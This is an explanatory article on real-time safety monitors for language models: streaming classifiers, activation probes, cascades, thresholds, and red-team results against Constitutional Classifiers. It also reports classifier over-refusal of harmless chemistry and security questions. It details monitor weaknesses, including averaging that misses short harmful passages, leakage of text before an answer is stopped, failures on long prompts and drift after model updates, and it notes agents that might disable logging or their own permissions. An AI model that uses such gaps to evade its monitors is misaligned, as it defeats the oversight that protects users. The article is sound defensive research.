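Auto mode's default rules require the classifier to block attempts to disable logging or change the agent's own permissions. These rules protect the monitor only while it is running, so developers also need to keep its settings and off switch where the agent cannot access them.

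## How do classifiers stop a language model during a harmful answer?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most chat services display the text as the model writes it. If the answer starts to explain how to make a chemical weapon, a monitor can stop it partway through. The monitor is usually a classifier, a model that scores how likely the unfinished text is to be harmful. It stops the answer when the score crosses the warning threshold.

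An answer usually becomes dangerous more gradually than an agent's command. The first sentence of a weapons recipe is not useful on its own, and the hazard boundary is the point where the text contains enough correct detail to be useful. The monitor therefore has some margin before it must intervene, but no formula gives the size of that margin. Waiting gives the monitor more evidence but also lets the user read more of the answer.

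### The request, the growing answer and the finished exchange

The earliest check is on the request, before the model has written anything. The monitor has to predict what the answer will contain, and the model may refuse even without the monitor. Checking the finished exchange lets the monitor use the full request and answer, but the service must then either make the user wait for the whole answer or show it first and withdraw it after the user may have read it.

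Checking the answer as it is generated avoids both problems, but the classifier has to judge an incomplete text. An explanation of how a poison works may go on to describe an antidote or a lethal dose. *FreoStream* (2026) cites this missing context as one reason such monitors often block sensitive but harmless answers.

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that one classifier trained on complete answers wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of harmless answers when it judged them whole, but 37 per cent when it judged them repeatedly as they grew. A version trained to score individual tokens wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of harmless answers and caught 97 per cent of harmful ones, on average after 18 per cent of the text. The test data may have made early detection easier, because almost 99 per cent of the harmful answers followed a harmful request, which the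 classifier also read.

Designers also choose how much text to judge at a time. *ADTGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) checks every token before releasing it. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions. Its monitor checks whole sentences while the model continues writing, and releases only those that pass. It caught 90.5 per cent of unsafe cases within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4 per cent of harmless ones.

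### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built classifiers to protect Anthropic's models against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry experiments but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each category, and the researchers added paraphrases and translations. The examples of permitted content were essential because they taught the classifier where forbidden content begins.

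One classifier checked the request, and another checked the answer as the model generated it. At every token, the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. During training, the researchers gradually replaced each token's score with the highest score so far. This matches how the classifier works in use, where a low score cannot restart an answer that it has already stopped.

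The researchers set the thresholds by trying many pairs of values and keeping the pair that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms. Under one limit, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

An earlier prototype of Anthropic's classifiers withstood more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every question in a field. But it also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. The improved version reduced the success rate of automated attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent. The refusal figure is based on only about 19 additional refusals in 5,000 conversations.

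Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the monitor stopped answers in time. They cut off each answer where the classifier would have stopped it and had a language model judge the part the user would have seen. In 117 of 10,000 attacks, that part already contained harmful information. Delays in stopping a flagged answer can also let harmful information through. During the prototype's trial, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

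### One high score or a running average

In this example with invented scores, a classifier scores two answers after every ten words and stops an answer when its score reaches 0.7. Each average covers the last three scores, or fewer at the start.

| Words written | Harmless: score | Harmless: average | Harmful: score | Harmful: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
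| 30 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.9 | 0.87 |

A monitor that acts on the first high score stops the harmful answer after 40 words. It also stops the harmless answer after 30 words, perhaps because that answer named a poison. A monitor that uses the running average leaves the harmless answer alone but stops the harmful one only after 60 words, so the user reads 20 more harmful words than with the first monitor.

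The average does not need the same threshold, however. A threshold of 0.6 would stop the harmful answer after 50 words and still let the harmless one continue. The main weakness of averaging is that it can miss a short harmful passage. A single score of 0.9 between two scores of 0.1 gives an average of only 0.37.

The service can also hold back the newest text. If it holds back the last 20 words, the user has seen only 40 words when the average reaches 0.7, the same as with the first rule. At 50 words a second, the text appears 0.4 seconds later.

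Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor to Anthropic's first system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They trained a detector on scores averaged over 16 tokens. Much shorter and much longer averages both let more attacks through. In use, the detector blends each new score with the previous average, so it has to store only that average.

Li and colleagues instead stop an answer once the classifier has flagged a set number of tokens. Raising this number from one to ten increased the share of stopped answers that were harmful from about 84 to 98 per cent, but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from about 99 to 91 per cent. Unlike the count in a persistence filter, this count never resets, so false flags are more likely to stop a long harmless answer than a short one.

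### Reading the model's activations

A separate classifier has to process all the text again, which takes a lot of computation. A probe avoids this by using the monitored model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates for each token. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate model needs about 8 billion, or 20,000 times as many.

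Training a probe to score unfinished text is hard because the researchers' labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer can start with the same harmless opening as a safe one. If every token in the harmful answer counted equally, the probe would learn to score the opening as harmful too. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores.

A probe takes little compute, but it may detect less than a separate model. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) compared a probe, a separate model and an adapter on 813 unsafe answers. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, used here to let the monitored model's own upper layers double as a classifier. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag at most 5 or 1 per cent of a set of safe answers. Delay is the median number of tokens between the start of the unsafe content and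 the flag.

| Detector | Caught (5% limit) | Delay (5% limit) | Caught (1% limit) | Delay (1% limit) | Added time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model | 84.7% | 7 | 61.0% | 17 | 85.9% |
| Probe | 71.8% | 7 | 48.5% | 12 | 1.6% |
| Adapter | 83.6% | 5 | 59.5% | 8.3 | 3.5% |

Under the stricter limit on false alarms, every detector missed more unsafe answers and reacted later. The monitored model was very small (0.6 billion parameters), and the probe read only three of its layers. Anthropic's probe used every layer and almost matched a small separate classifier on recorded attacks.

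### Cascades

A cascade puts a detector that uses little compute in front of one that uses more. Anthropic needed a cascade because its next classifier was more accurate than the first system but used 50 per cent more compute. This exchange classifier reads the request and the growing answer together. The words "heat gently for twenty minutes" could come from a soup recipe or from instructions for making something dangerous, and the request usually makes clear which.

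In the final system, a probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5 per cent of traffic, to a separate classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores, whereas the second stage of Claude Code's auto mode decides alone. Since a high probe score leads to a second check instead of a refusal, the probe's threshold can be low. Combining the scores also helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, while two separate classifiers agreed with each other more often.

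Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four versions of the system. They counted a weakness as serious if a single attack method got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier type | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
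| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. Anthropic says the final system uses about 1 per cent as much compute as the model itself. The improvement in security is less certain because testers found so few weaknesses. At the earlier system's rate, they would have expected to find about four in 198,000 attempts, but would still have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance.

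The size of the fall in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's announcement reports an 87 per cent drop, from the 2025 figure of 0.38 per cent to 0.05 per cent. Measured from the 0.073 per cent in the table, the drop is about a third, and the cascade without a probe had an even lower refusal rate. These refusal rates include any correct refusals.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed the probes now running on Google's Gemini models. The researchers studied requests for help with cyberattacks and checked only the prompt, not the answer as it was generated. Their cascade allows prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. When the language model judged about 8 per cent of prompts, the cascade made slightly fewer weighted errors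 than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

The probe's threshold was chosen by giving the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. Each missed attack still counts as worse than each false alarm, because the weights apply to rates and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a missed attack counts about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm.

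### Catching the harmful part of a long session

Most of these detectors learn from one label for a whole exchange. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) instead divided long agent sessions into requests, actions and explanations, and labelled more than a million of these chunks. Their probe for a model from Reflection AI also keeps a running memory of the session. Its score should rise at a harmful request and fall if the model refuses, so that the refusal isn't blocked.

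The probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful chunks with a threshold meant to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions. A general-purpose language model reading the text caught 72.7 per cent. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained specifically for the task. On single requests, the language models did better when false alarms had to be rare.

The researchers also replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against the model. The estimated share of attacks that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent, and most flags came before the answer began. The attackers had never faced this probe, so the test does not show how well the probe would resist people who could adapt to it.

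In the speed tests, the service held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 users, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds when the probe shared the model's processors. When the probe ran on its own processor, it reduced the service's output by only 0.6 per cent.

### Over-refusal on particular topics

Over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests or answers, mostly affects people whose work resembles the forbidden topic. The 2025 classifiers raised the overall refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, but Sharma and colleagues found that they blocked a further 3.4 per cent of harmless chemistry conversations. They also wrongly flagged 26 per cent of a set of very difficult chemistry questions, compared with 1.5 per cent of an easier set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

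Classifiers also flag harmless cybersecurity questions, since defenders and attackers ask similar things. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts but 6.7 per cent of harmless security questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model doing the same job, flagged 0.3 per cent of the ordinary prompts and 14.1 per cent of the security questions.

### When a threshold no longer fits

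*Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on a curated collection of harmless prompts may flag a very different share of those in real use. For example, with its thresholds fixed at the 5 per cent setting, the Reflection AI probe flagged 0.56 per cent of harmless sessions in a separate collection of programming work and 5.73 per cent of harmless security requests in another test.

Length can matter even more. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens:

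| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest average in a short window, with learned weights | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first probe missed only 14 per cent of short attacks, but in a long prompt, the harmless text dilutes the few harmful lines until the probe's average score barely changes. Taking the highest running average solves this but gives a harmless prompt many more chances to cross the threshold. The third probe, which was selected, gives the most weight to the most informative tokens within each window of ten. Training another type of probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones.

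There is less evidence on languages. Sharma and colleagues found that a greater variety of altered training examples, including translations, generally improved detection. This supports using varied examples overall, but developers still need to measure detection in each language separately.

A probe's threshold can also stop working when developers update the monitored model, because the update changes the activations the probe reads. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested ways to detect this. Checking whether the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones missed most of the damaging updates. Looking for general changes in the data caught most of them but also flagged about half of the harmless updates. The best check was to run a trusted set of harmless prompts through the updated model and count how many crossed the existing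 threshold.
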